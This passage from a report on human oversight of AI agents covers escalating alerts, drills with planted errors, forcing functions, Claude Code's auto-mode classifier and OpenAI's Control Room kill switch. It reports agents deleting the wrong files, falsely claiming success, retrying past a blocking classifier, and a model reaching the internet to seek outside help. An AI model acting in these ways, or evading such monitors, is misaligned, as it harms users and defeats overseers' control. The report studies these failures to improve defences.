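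A second recipient helps most when the two people are unlikely to be away at the same time. If each has a 60% chance of responding in time and their absences are unrelated, the chance that at least one responds is 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). If they are always away at the same times, the chance is still 60%. A colleague in another time zone may therefore be a better choice than one who works the same hours.

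Escalation also spreads false alarms. In the earlier example, nine of the 109 alerts were real. If a third of the alerts went unanswered for two minutes, Priya would receive about 36, and only three of those would be real. She would probably start to ignore them. It makes more sense to escalate only alerts about ongoing harm that is hard to reverse and leave the rest on Sam's screen.

The timings have to suit how quickly the harm happens. If the deletion takes only seconds, as in the earlier database example, the alert should offer to restore the backup rather than to stop the agent.

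Organisations that want this kind of escalation from OpenAI's alerts have to arrange much of it themselves. OpenAI tells customers to check that their server acknowledges delivery and passes the message to the right team. That acknowledgement is automatic, so it doesn't show that anyone has read the alert. Customers need a separate system that waits for a person to respond and contacts someone else if nobody does. People with personal accounts can't use the workspace alerts, and OpenAI directs them to the in-product guidance shown when a conversation pauses or stops.

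## What user education can change

When Sam gets back from lunch and finds an alert on his screen, education might help him tell whether to believe it and know what to do after he presses "stop". It can't make the monitor detect more or get the alert to his phone. In the earlier calculation, operators noticed alerts for 684 of every 1,000 harmful actions and stopped 287. If training didn't change how many alerts they noticed, they could stop at most 684, and only if they judged every alert correctly and acted on it in time. Raising correct judgement from 0.70 to 0.80 and timely action from 0.60 to 0.75 would increase the number stopped to 410.

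Education for agent users can have four aims, and a course may achieve one without the others:

- knowing what agents get wrong
- knowing what an alert means
- practising the response
- keeping the skill to judge the agent's work

### What agent users would learn

Users need to know which signs of good work are unreliable. An agent's own report is one, since the agent that Kumar and colleagues tested claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures. Citations are another. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without help from a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92%. Physicians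 may have rated a source as supportive partly because they already believed the answer, so the citation may not have caused the whole difference. It therefore helps agent users to open the source, or read the test that supposedly passed, before counting it as evidence. A course that taught only suspicion would lose some of the 12-point gain in accuracy, because users would also reject correct advice.

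Users also need to know that an alert is only a reason to review the agent's actions, as OpenAI cautions, and that a lack of alerts doesn't prove the agent is acting safely. Telling users roughly how often each kind of alert has turned out to be real would help, because some kinds may need only a quick look while others justify stopping the agent at once.

For the response itself, OpenAI's developer documentation has instructions that apply once the monitor has blocked a request. The customer's software should send no further actions for that conversation and should not retry automatically. The customer should preserve the request and response IDs, the tool calls and its own application records. The person responsible should then compare the agent's actions with the intended work and review any changes already made. A user who has received only an alert has to stop the agent first. For Sam,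 whose agent was deleting photographs instead of build files, the steps might be:

1. Stop the agent, then watch the number of files in the folder for a few seconds to make sure that it has stopped falling.
2. Save the conversation, the list of commands and the alert before restarting anything.
3. Compare the commands with the original request, which covered only build files.
4. Look for other changes, including any from before the alert, and restore the missing photographs from last night's backup into a separate folder, so that the old copies don't overwrite this morning's edits.

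Asking the agent what happened and telling it to fix the problem, as many users would be tempted to do, restarts a system that has just misread an instruction. Its explanation may be as unreliable as its reports of success. Saving the records early also matters because OpenAI warns that its alerts are not a complete audit history.

Users need to understand a task to check an agent's work on it. The researchers in Passi and Singh's fruit-fly case could recognise the agent's shortcut only because they knew how to do the analysis properly. A short course on agents cannot teach that knowledge, and people may lose it if they stop doing the work themselves.

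### Information and reminders

Employers have long trained staff to deal with phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or downloading malicious software. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed an eight-month experiment with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The organisation randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent each person a fake phishing email every month. In four groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page, either static or interactive, with either general advice or advice about that email. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error message.

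Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, averaged over the ten emails used. The wording of the email made a much larger difference, with 1.8% of recipients clicking in a message about an Outlook password and 30.8% in one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once.

Employees also had to take a yearly online security course. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had finished it and how often they clicked. Those who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier. The timing of the course was not randomised, but it depended mostly on when each person was hired, so there is little reason to expect that the groups differed in other ways.

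The small effect of the training pages may be due more to how they were delivered than to what they contained. Only people who clicked saw a page, so after the first month about nine in ten employees in the training groups had received no training. Over half of the visits lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed the training in only 24% of visits. A person who read a whole page may have gained more than 1.7 points.

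There is some evidence for this, but it is hard to interpret. In the interactive groups, people who had completed a lesson were 19% less likely to click on a later phishing email than people who hadn't. Completing a static page showed no such benefit, and each additional static page completed was associated with about 18.5% higher odds of clicking. Ho and colleagues argue that if the benefit appeared only because conscientious people complete more training, the static pages should have shown it too. That argument isn't conclusive, because answering every question in an interactive lesson takes more effort than scrolling to a button, so the people who finish a lesson may be more conscientious than those who finish a static page. Also, only people who keep clicking on phishing emails get the chance to complete several pages.

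Other researchers have reported better results. Ho and colleagues describe a study by Siadati and others of eight months of phishing training at a company with 19,000 employees. It concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive phishing emails. The company chose at random which emails people received but had no randomised untrained group, so the researchers estimated the effect with a statistical model. Earlier laboratory studies were also favourable, but they used volunteers, who in one case spent 15 minutes on the training, whereas hospital staff had other work to do.

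Ho and colleagues also report a later experiment by Lain and others, in which training pages helped slightly, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests helped just as much. The training pages may therefore have worked by reminding people of the danger rather than through what they taught.

Spotting phishing emails resembles only part of an agent user's job. The fake emails came without an alert, so employees had to notice the danger on their own while doing other work, as users must when the monitor misses something. But if a product showed users a page of advice after each mistaken approval, they would probably close it just as fast.

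### Practice with automation that fails

In 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people learn more from experiencing a failure than from hearing about one, and reported the results in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following the instructions. The students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. The students could also check the tanks, flows and temperatures themselves.

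All the students were told that the aid might fail and that they should check it. During training, half of them worked with an aid that never failed. For the other half, the aid stayed silent on two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had caught and missed. Both groups then took a 100-minute test in which the aid handled nine faults correctly and stayed silent on the tenth.

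| Failure in the test | Only warned of failures | Met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Aid silent for the first time | 80% missed the fault | 18% missed the fault |
| Aid silent again, three faults later | 22% missed it | 18% missed it |
| Aid raises the alarm but names the wrong fault | About 74% accepted the diagnosis | About 74% accepted the diagnosis |

Students who received only the warning had gained little from it. They then learned nearly as much from encountering one failure during the test as the others had learned in training. Such practice would let agent users encounter their first unexpected failure in a practice folder instead of a customer database.

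The last row shows that the lesson was narrow. Students who had experienced missed alarms looked at the system more often while the aid was silent, about 19 times a minute compared with 14, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during training. Those students later checked diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. People seem to learn which function of a machine to distrust. Users of agents would therefore need practice with a monitor that misses a harmful action and, separately, with an agent that wrongly reports success.

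A larger experiment supports the idea that experiencing wrong advice helps users catch it later. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey used a similar simulation with 88 engineering students, and again warned all of them to check. Half received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen one before. The early failure also led students to check more of the relevant readings over the next two hours, although students who had not experienced it already checked 92%.

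Few people in either group accepted the wrong diagnosis, whereas about three-quarters did in the 2008 experiment. This may be because Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test in diagnosing faults by hand. That explanation is a guess, since the two experiments differed in other ways too, but it fits the idea that people check better when they know how to do the work.

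These results are encouraging for drills, but they have limits. The students had two small side tasks, recording a reading every minute and clicking an icon whenever it appeared, but they worked for only a few hours and knew that it was an experiment. Training and testing took place on the same day, so the studies don't show whether the students would have been as careful a month later. An engineer may see thousands of correct actions in the five months after encountering one planted failure.

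### Courses in AI literacy

AI literacy usually means a general understanding of what AI systems can do and where they fail. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether physicians trained in AI literacy would still follow wrong advice. They recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

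In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received correct advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Graders did not know which group a physician was in. The scores cover all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the errors lowered scores only in those three cases, the loss there was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT.

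The trial shows that a large weakness remained after 20 hours of instruction. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points as well, or 30. The remaining weakness is consistent with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and with the spacecraft experiments, in which practice made errors less common but did not eliminate them.

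A follow-up trial suggests that the timing of the information matters. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases, again with planted errors in half of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The second group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light, based on ratings by three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

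The traffic light gave the physicians new information about the particular answer, beyond what they had already learned, much as an alert from an agent monitor does. The trial did not separate the light's effect from that of the general accuracy figure. Still, the trained physicians used an automated warning that they could have ignored, while working on one patient at a time with the warning right beside the advice.

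Some teachers combine instruction with practice. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. For agent users, the equivalent would be a short lesson followed by a supervised session with an agent that makes mistakes.

### Why knowledge may not become action

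Several explanations are plausible for people who know better and still accept a harmful action, and the studies support them to different degrees.

Harm is rare, so people may stop expecting it. The students who missed the first silent fault had just watched the aid handle nine faults correctly. But Reichenbach and colleagues varied the number of correct diagnoses before the first failure and found no significant effect. Among students meeting a first failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 after 20. So few students made this error that the comparison could have missed a real effect, and 20 correct diagnoses in two hours is very different from months of an agent working properly. There is better evidence that a single failure makes people more careful than that each additional success makes them less so.

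Workload is a better-supported explanation. As the research on complacency showed, people check automation less when other tasks compete for their attention. Ho and colleagues suspect that visits to their training pages were short for a similar reason, since people treat security as secondary to the job they are trying to do. They found no sign that employees had tired of the training itself, as people completed 23% of the lessons they saw for the first time and 24% of the repeats.

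Attention can also fail during the check. Of the 11 students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, five had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five seemed to have little or no awareness of what they had looked at. Users taught a rule such as "always check the file list before approving" could likewise open the list without taking in what it shows. This is a reason to teach users what to expect, for example by having them say, before they open the list, which folder should appear in it.

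In earlier studies that Ho and colleagues review, the benefit of security training, measured with quizzes and sorting exercises, disappeared after one to five months. In the hospital data, people who had just finished the yearly course were no better at avoiding phishing emails than people who had taken it long before. Forgetting therefore can't be the main reason for the course's poor results, and what people learned apparently didn't change their behaviour even while it was fresh.

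*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested whether time pressure makes automation bias worse among pathologists, who examine tissue for signs of disease. Automation bias in its purest form occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, but there were so few cases that the study could easily have missed a difference. When people did go along with wrong AI output, time pressure may have made their errors more severe. The study did not test the kind of pressure a programmer feels when stopping an agent means missing a deadline and explaining why.

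### Whether supervising agents weakens the skills it needs

Overseeing agents may make even a well-trained user worse at overseeing them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the task. People keep these abilities by using them, and someone who hands the task to an agent has fewer chances to look for evidence, weigh alternatives or notice that something is odd. A beginner who starts out with agents may never acquire the skill. As agents improve, the remaining failures become rarer and harder, and the person who has to deal with them is out of practice.

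The argument builds on Bainbridge (1983), who pointed out that when an operator in an industrial plant has to take over from automation, something has probably gone wrong already and ordinary actions may not fix it. The operator therefore needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. A user who receives an alert about an unfamiliar command is often neither.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents on human approval. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, developers may, without anyone intending it, reward agents for summaries that are easy to skim, which makes faults even harder for users to find.

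It is uncertain how much of this already happens. The paper draws on research on automation in other fields, developers' accounts of losing touch with their code, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call some of this evidence early. The essay study is also weak evidence about whether programmers can recognise a destructive command.

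The studies of coding agents give partial support. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, advanced programmers fixed far more of the hidden faults than beginners did, so skill seems to matter. But experience with agents made no measurable difference. If agents quickly eroded skill, people with more of that experience should have fixed fewer faults, though a study of 36 participants could have missed a moderate effect. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. This was more likely a lapse of attention than a loss of skill, since people are unlikely to forget what a destructive command does in one afternoon.

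Tiredness and lost knowledge need different remedies. Rest may restore attention, but it will not bring back knowledge that someone has lost over a year. Practising the work unaided does little for a person who is only tired.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise partway through a longer plan. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The evidence above can't settle this disagreement. Settling it would require testing the same people's unaided work before they start using agents and again after several months, and comparing them with a similar group who kept doing the work themselves.

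### Fatigue training, rotation and planted errors

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both agent developers and the organisations that use agents. They ran no experiments, so any evidence for their proposals about people and training has to come from elsewhere.

| Proposal | What it involves | Closest evidence in the studies above |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue training | Users learn to notice when their attention is slipping | No test by Mitchell and colleagues |
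| Rotation | Users move between tasks, or between work with and without AI | No test by Mitchell and colleagues |
| Unaided practice | Users regularly do the underlying task themselves | Indirect: advanced programmers found more faults |
| Training in critical evaluation | Users learn which errors to expect and how to check claims | Qazi and colleagues found that trained physicians still followed wrong advice, but had no untrained group |
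| Planted errors | Organisations insert known mistakes to see whether users catch them | Students checked more after meeting failures, though only within one session |

Fatigue training is difficult because users have to notice their attention lapsing when they are already less attentive. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the programmers who missed a hidden fault were confident in their work. Rotation doesn't depend on users noticing their own lapses, but the person who takes over needs time to find out what the agent has been doing. For a ten-minute task, that delay could outweigh the benefit.

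Planted errors have the best support, and they can be used for both training and measurement. Anthropic used planted commands only to measure how often testers refused them. An organisation could also show each user which planted errors they missed. Planting errors also gives operators more reason to read each alert, because a larger share of alerts deserve action. If a team plants 10 harmful-looking actions in the earlier example of 109 alerts, and the monitor flags all of them, that share rises from 8% to 16%.

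Managers who judged an operator on five planted errors would often be wrong. An operator who catches 90% of such errors will catch all five 59% of the time, and one who catches only 60% will do so 8% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for performance reviews, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without supervising any better. UC San Diego Health assured its employees that their phishing test results would not affect their employment. The same promise would make sense for agent users, since someone who fears punishment for a miss has a motive to stop everything the agent does.

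Operators may also come to assume that a strange alert is only a test, so they must respond to every alert as if it were real and learn afterwards which ones were planted. The planted action must be harmless, either because only the displayed text is false, as in Anthropic's experiment, or because the agent is working on disposable copies.

A first drill for someone like Sam might take half an hour. He gives an agent a familiar task in a copied folder, and the agent departs from normal work in four planned ways. The monitor flags a harmless action, then a harmful one. Later the agent does something harmful that the monitor misses, and finally it reports success on an unfinished task. Sam has to stop the agent when necessary, save the records, compare and repair. Afterwards he sees what he caught, what he missed and how long each response took. The drill includes a harmless flagged action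 so that he doesn't learn to stop at every alert. It separates the last two events because students in the spacecraft experiments did not apply a lesson about one kind of failure to the other. Nobody has shown that this particular drill works.

### A trial of education for agent users

None of the studies above is a trial of education for people who supervise AI agents, but each has part of what such a trial would need. The phishing experiment had random assignment and ran for months, and the spacecraft experiments used planted failures. Qazi and colleagues measured the effect of errors in AI advice, but not the effect of the course.

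A trial could randomly assign users of AI agents to three groups. The first would receive only the product's usual documentation, the second a half-hour lesson, and the third a ten-minute lesson followed by a twenty-minute drill. Because both kinds of training last half an hour, comparing them would show whether practice works better than information, without a difference in training time confounding the result. The researchers should analyze everyone in their assigned group, including people who skip the training, because some employees will skip it too.

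All participants would then supervise an agent doing ordinary work in a realistic but disposable environment, while doing other tasks themselves. The researchers would plant harmful actions, some with an alert and some without, along with alerts about harmless actions. To intervene correctly, a participant would have to stop the agent before it did a set amount of damage and find everything that needed repair. Whoever scores the responses should not know which training a participant had.

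Needless stops are as important to count as correct ones. Suppose the trial found this:

| | Flagged harmful actions stopped | Flagged harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | 60% | 10% |
| Lesson and drill | 80% | 30% |

With 9 real alerts and 100 false ones, trained users would stop about two more harmful actions, but also 20 more harmless ones. The first column alone would make this look like a success. On the bell-curve model used earlier for monitors, harmful and harmless actions would be about 1.5 standard deviations apart in users' judgement without training and 1.4 with it. Trained users would stop the agent more often without being better at telling when they should. That might still be worthwhile if the harms were serious.

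Retesting the same people a month later would hide the benefit of the drill, because the first test would train the control group. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the untrained group had nearly caught up after meeting a single failure during the test. Testing each person only once would be cleaner, with a random third of each group tested on the same day, a third after one month and a third after five months. The later dates cover the period over which the benefits of security training disappeared in earlier studies.

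With one planted action per person, such a trial would need about 170 people for each group at each date, or roughly 1,500 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 65% in correct interventions. This is not much more than the 1,053 testers whom Anthropic paid for its experiment. Detecting an effect as small as the 1.7 points in the phishing experiment would take around 6,000 people per group with one test each, and an improvement that small would hardly justify half an hour of everyone's time.

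## Technical controls that make the agent wait or stop

Drills help Sam only if he is there when an alert arrives and remembers what to do. A forcing function relies less on his memory. Don Norman's *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988) described forcing functions as constraints that prevent the next step when one fails. For example, a microwave oven won't run with its door open. The 2013 edition also covers the dead man's switch, which stops a train when the driver lets go of it.

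Some forcing functions for agents make users think before they answer, for instance by asking for a reason or hiding the AI's suggestion until they have made their own choice. Approval requests hold an action until a person or another program allows it. A timeout, like the switch on the train, stops the agent if nobody responds.

Norman also warned that people get rid of forcing functions that annoy them. In the United States, new cars of the 1974 model year had an interlock that kept them from starting until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Many owners disconnected it, and Congress ended the requirement in October 1974.

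### Making users think before they answer

Some forcing functions interrupt people at the moment of decision, whereas training tries to change how they will think later. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) cite clinical studies in which such interruptions improved doctors' diagnoses more than teaching did. To test the approach with AI advice, they asked 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but some of its suggestions were wrong.

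Each forcing design delayed or hid the AI's suggestion. In one, participants chose for themselves before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice. In another, they waited 30 seconds and were told in a message that the AI was processing the image. In the third, they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button. The researchers compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the suggestion and explanation at once.

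Participants relied less on wrong suggestions with the forcing designs, though they still accepted some in cases where they would have done better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the users least inclined to check an agent's work might benefit least.

If a coding agent made its user wait 30 seconds before each of 50 approvals, the session would last 25 minutes longer, and many people would spend the time reading email. Asking the user for a decision before showing what the agent proposes looks more promising, if the product does this only for rare, serious actions. Before showing Sam the files it was about to delete, the product could ask him which folder they should be in. He would answer "build" and then see that they were in a folder of photographs. The meal experiment supports this only indirectly,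 since choosing an ingredient takes far less knowledge than judging a command.

Less evidence supports asking users to give a reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says the 2021 experiment made people consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but Buçinca and colleagues describe no such condition. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom and colleagues, 2010) reports discouraging results from a hospital. It compared an alert that demanded a response with an ordinary one, both warning against prescribing anti-inflammatory painkillers with warfarin, a blood thinner. Clinicians dropped the order after 25% of the alerts that demanded a response and 28% of the ordinary ones.

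### Holding an order until someone clears it

Blocking the order had a much larger effect in another trial by Strom and colleagues, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010). They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to the alert or to usual practice. The alert appeared when a clinician tried to combine warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can make warfarin cause serious bleeding, and it left almost no way to continue.

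Clinicians who were blocked dropped the order in 111 of 194 cases (57%), compared with 20 of 148 (14%) in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, or about one known delay for every 49 alerts. Two of the patients needed the antibiotic and two needed warfarin. The main result was based on orders rather than bleeds, so it can't show whether the block did more good than harm.

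Some patients need both drugs, and a rule about drug pairs can't identify them. A block on an agent can likewise stop a necessary action. If a monitor prevents an agent from deleting a corrupted file that is keeping a company's website offline, the outage continues until someone lifts the block. Strict blocks therefore need a quick route to a person who can lift them.

### What Claude Code's auto mode blocks

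In auto mode, the agent can read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project without approval, because the user can review and reverse those edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, wait for the classifier's approval.

Anthropic built the classifier in two stages. The first is a fast filter tuned to block too much, and the second is a slower stage that rechecks whatever the filter blocked. The second stage cut the share of ordinary actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it raised the share of real oversteps missed from 6.6% to 17%.

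The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into approving something. When the company tried including explanations and tool output, the classifier became worse at recognising oversteps.

The classifier's more than 20 default blocking rules cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. The classifier must also treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should block this because that job might belong to someone else.

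In auto mode, some actions remain blocked even when the user asks for them. Anthropic calls these blocks "hard denies", and by default they cover sending code or secrets to an outside party. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own hard denies.

The session usually continues after a block. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method and not to work around the block. A false alarm therefore tends to cause one retry, which is far less serious than a delay in a patient's treatment. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one denial.

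Retries also give the agent more chances to get a harmful action past the classifier. If the classifier had a 17% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The true figure is probably lower, because the attempts would be similar and the classifier would tend to judge them alike. The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterward.

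### Handing the decision back to the user

Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running without an interface for asking a user, it ends the process.

Random false alarms should rarely cause a return to manual approval. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, 20 blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average, and the chance that any particular three harmless actions would all be blocked is about one in 16 million. A return to manual approval therefore usually means that the agent keeps trying something the classifier blocks. The agent may be about to do damage, or the user may want the action and the classifier may have failed to recognise their consent.

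Telling these apart takes more thought than an ordinary approval, and the user may have stopped following the task after leaving the agent to work alone, perhaps for hours. Users of auto mode will have answered fewer prompts than Anthropic's testers, so they may be less habituated to them. But in Yan's experiment, filtering out harmless requests did not help people block more overreach. A tired user who wants the agent to finish can also approve everything it asks for.

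The prompt should at least look different from an ordinary one. It could list the blocked actions with the reason for each, and keep the agent stopped if the user closes the prompt without reading it. Nobody seems to have published a test of how well people judge these requests.

Auto mode also shifts much of the judgement from users to the developer. Anthropic writes the default rules and decides how the classifier should interpret consent. Users can edit what the classifier trusts, blocks and allows, but many will probably keep the defaults, so a badly written rule affects far more projects than one user's careless click does. However, Anthropic can correct a rule once for everybody, and the classifier did far better than the testers on the planted commands (89% against 13.6%).

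When the safety of a change depends on what the user meant, the user can still review it, but they have to realise it is risky without being prompted to look.

### Stopping when nobody responds

Cars offer some evidence of what happens when a machine acts without waiting for a person. A forward collision warning alerts the driver to an obstacle, and automatic emergency braking also applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react in time. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems in reducing front-to-rear crash rates* (Cicchino, 2017) compared crash rates for cars with and without these systems, using police reports from 22 US states.

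| System | Fewer crashes into the vehicle ahead | Fewer such crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% | 20% |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50% | 56% |

A 2022 analysis of newer cars by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which pools data from carmakers and the US government, found a wider difference. Cars with warnings alone had 16% fewer crashes, and cars with both warnings and automatic braking had 49% fewer. Neither study assigned the systems at random. Buyers who pay for safety equipment may drive more carefully, and cars with braking may have better sensors than cars that only warn. Still, automatic braking seems to prevent many crashes that warnings don't.

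The same arrangement would have helped Sam. If the product had stopped his agent after an alert went unanswered for 60 seconds, he would have lost 400 photographs instead of 6,000.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set a time limit for investigating alerts in its own research, but people have to enforce it. OpenAI's technical report says that the most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (Otto, 2026) says that unresolved issues would pause the work automatically, but the technical report leaves that step to the teams.

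Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the rule applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. In August, OpenAI extended it to all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

The 30-minute wait before the pause can begin well after the agent goes wrong. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, and the company aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the check, the alert and the wait each took the full 30 minutes, an agent could continue for 90 minutes before the pause.

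Staff took even longer to stop the model that reached the live internet on 20 September, although a responder began reviewing the alert within three minutes. They expected the system to stop the run automatically, but it didn't. According to Origo's *Aggasztó dolgot művelt az OpenAI mesterséges intelligenciája, inkább leállították* (2026), a Hungarian news report, staff were then unsure whether to stop it by hand, and did so only after two and a half hours. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* adds that the agent sent an outside chatbot a test question and then 18 requests for help with its task.

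The 30-minute rule, as Help Net Security describes it, should have applied to this run. An automatic stop that doesn't work may be worse than having none, because people wait for it instead of acting.

### Whether OpenAI's automatic stop now exists

In August, OpenAI was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if paged staff didn't respond quickly. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every job has an ID, which the software running the model checks with Control Room before the model produces any output. After Control Room marks a job as terminated, the model can take up to 35 seconds to stop producing output for it, because the software stores recent permissions to cope with the number of requests.

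A monitor can itself send the stop order to Control Room, so OpenAI now has an automatic stop for its research. There is no public evidence that an unanswered page triggers it. Raj and 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, both describe stops that follow a decision to intervene, and neither mentions a timer that starts when staff receive a page. The planned timeout may matter less if the monitor stops the most dangerous jobs without waiting for staff, but it would still be useful when the monitor only alerts them.

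If Control Room goes down or someone tampers with it, a dead man's switch keeps the models from producing output until the service returns. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this safeguard already covered research on frontier models in November, and OpenAI was about to extend it to other research. The company also keeps checking for models running outside the system, since that would be an easy way to bypass it.

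Stopping the model does not necessarily stop everything it has started. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may keep running. Harm can also occur within those 35 seconds. At five files a second, Sam's agent would delete another 175 photographs in that time, and the two-second database deletion would finish before the stop took effect.

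### When stopping is better than alerting

When a monitor flags an action, it can either stop the agent or alert someone and let the agent continue. Six quantities can be used to compare the drawbacks of the two options. In the example below, the first value comes from the earlier case of 109 alerts, and the others are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a flagged action is harmful | 0.083 |
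| H | Cost of the harm | 1,000 minutes of work |
| S | Cost of a needless stop | 10 minutes |
| r | Share of real alerts on which a person stops the agent in time | 0.3 |
| f | Share of false alerts on which a person stops the agent | 0.1 |
| a | Cost of reviewing an alert | 1 minute |

The average cost of a flag is then

alerting: p(1 − r)H + (1 − p)fS + a

stopping: (1 − p)S

With alerting, the organisation pays for harms that people fail to stop, for harmless work that they stop by mistake, and for the time they spend reviewing. With automatic stopping, it pays for every needless stop. Stopping is therefore better when

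p(1 − r)H + a > (1 − p)(1 − f)S

In the example, the left side is 59.1 and the right side is 8.3, so stopping is much better. The next table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

| Case | Average cost of alerting | Average cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 minutes | 9 minutes |
| A needless stop costs 200 minutes | 77 minutes | 183 minutes |
| People stop 90% of real harms in time | 10.2 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
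| Only 0.9% of flagged actions are harmful | 8.3 minutes | 9.9 minutes |

Alerting becomes the better choice once a needless stop wastes more than about 72 minutes. That could happen if stopping the agent halfway through moving a company's customer records leaves them split between two systems. The last row shows the earlier case in which the agent became ten times safer. A product that stops the agent on every flag may therefore need to switch some flags to alerts as agents improve.

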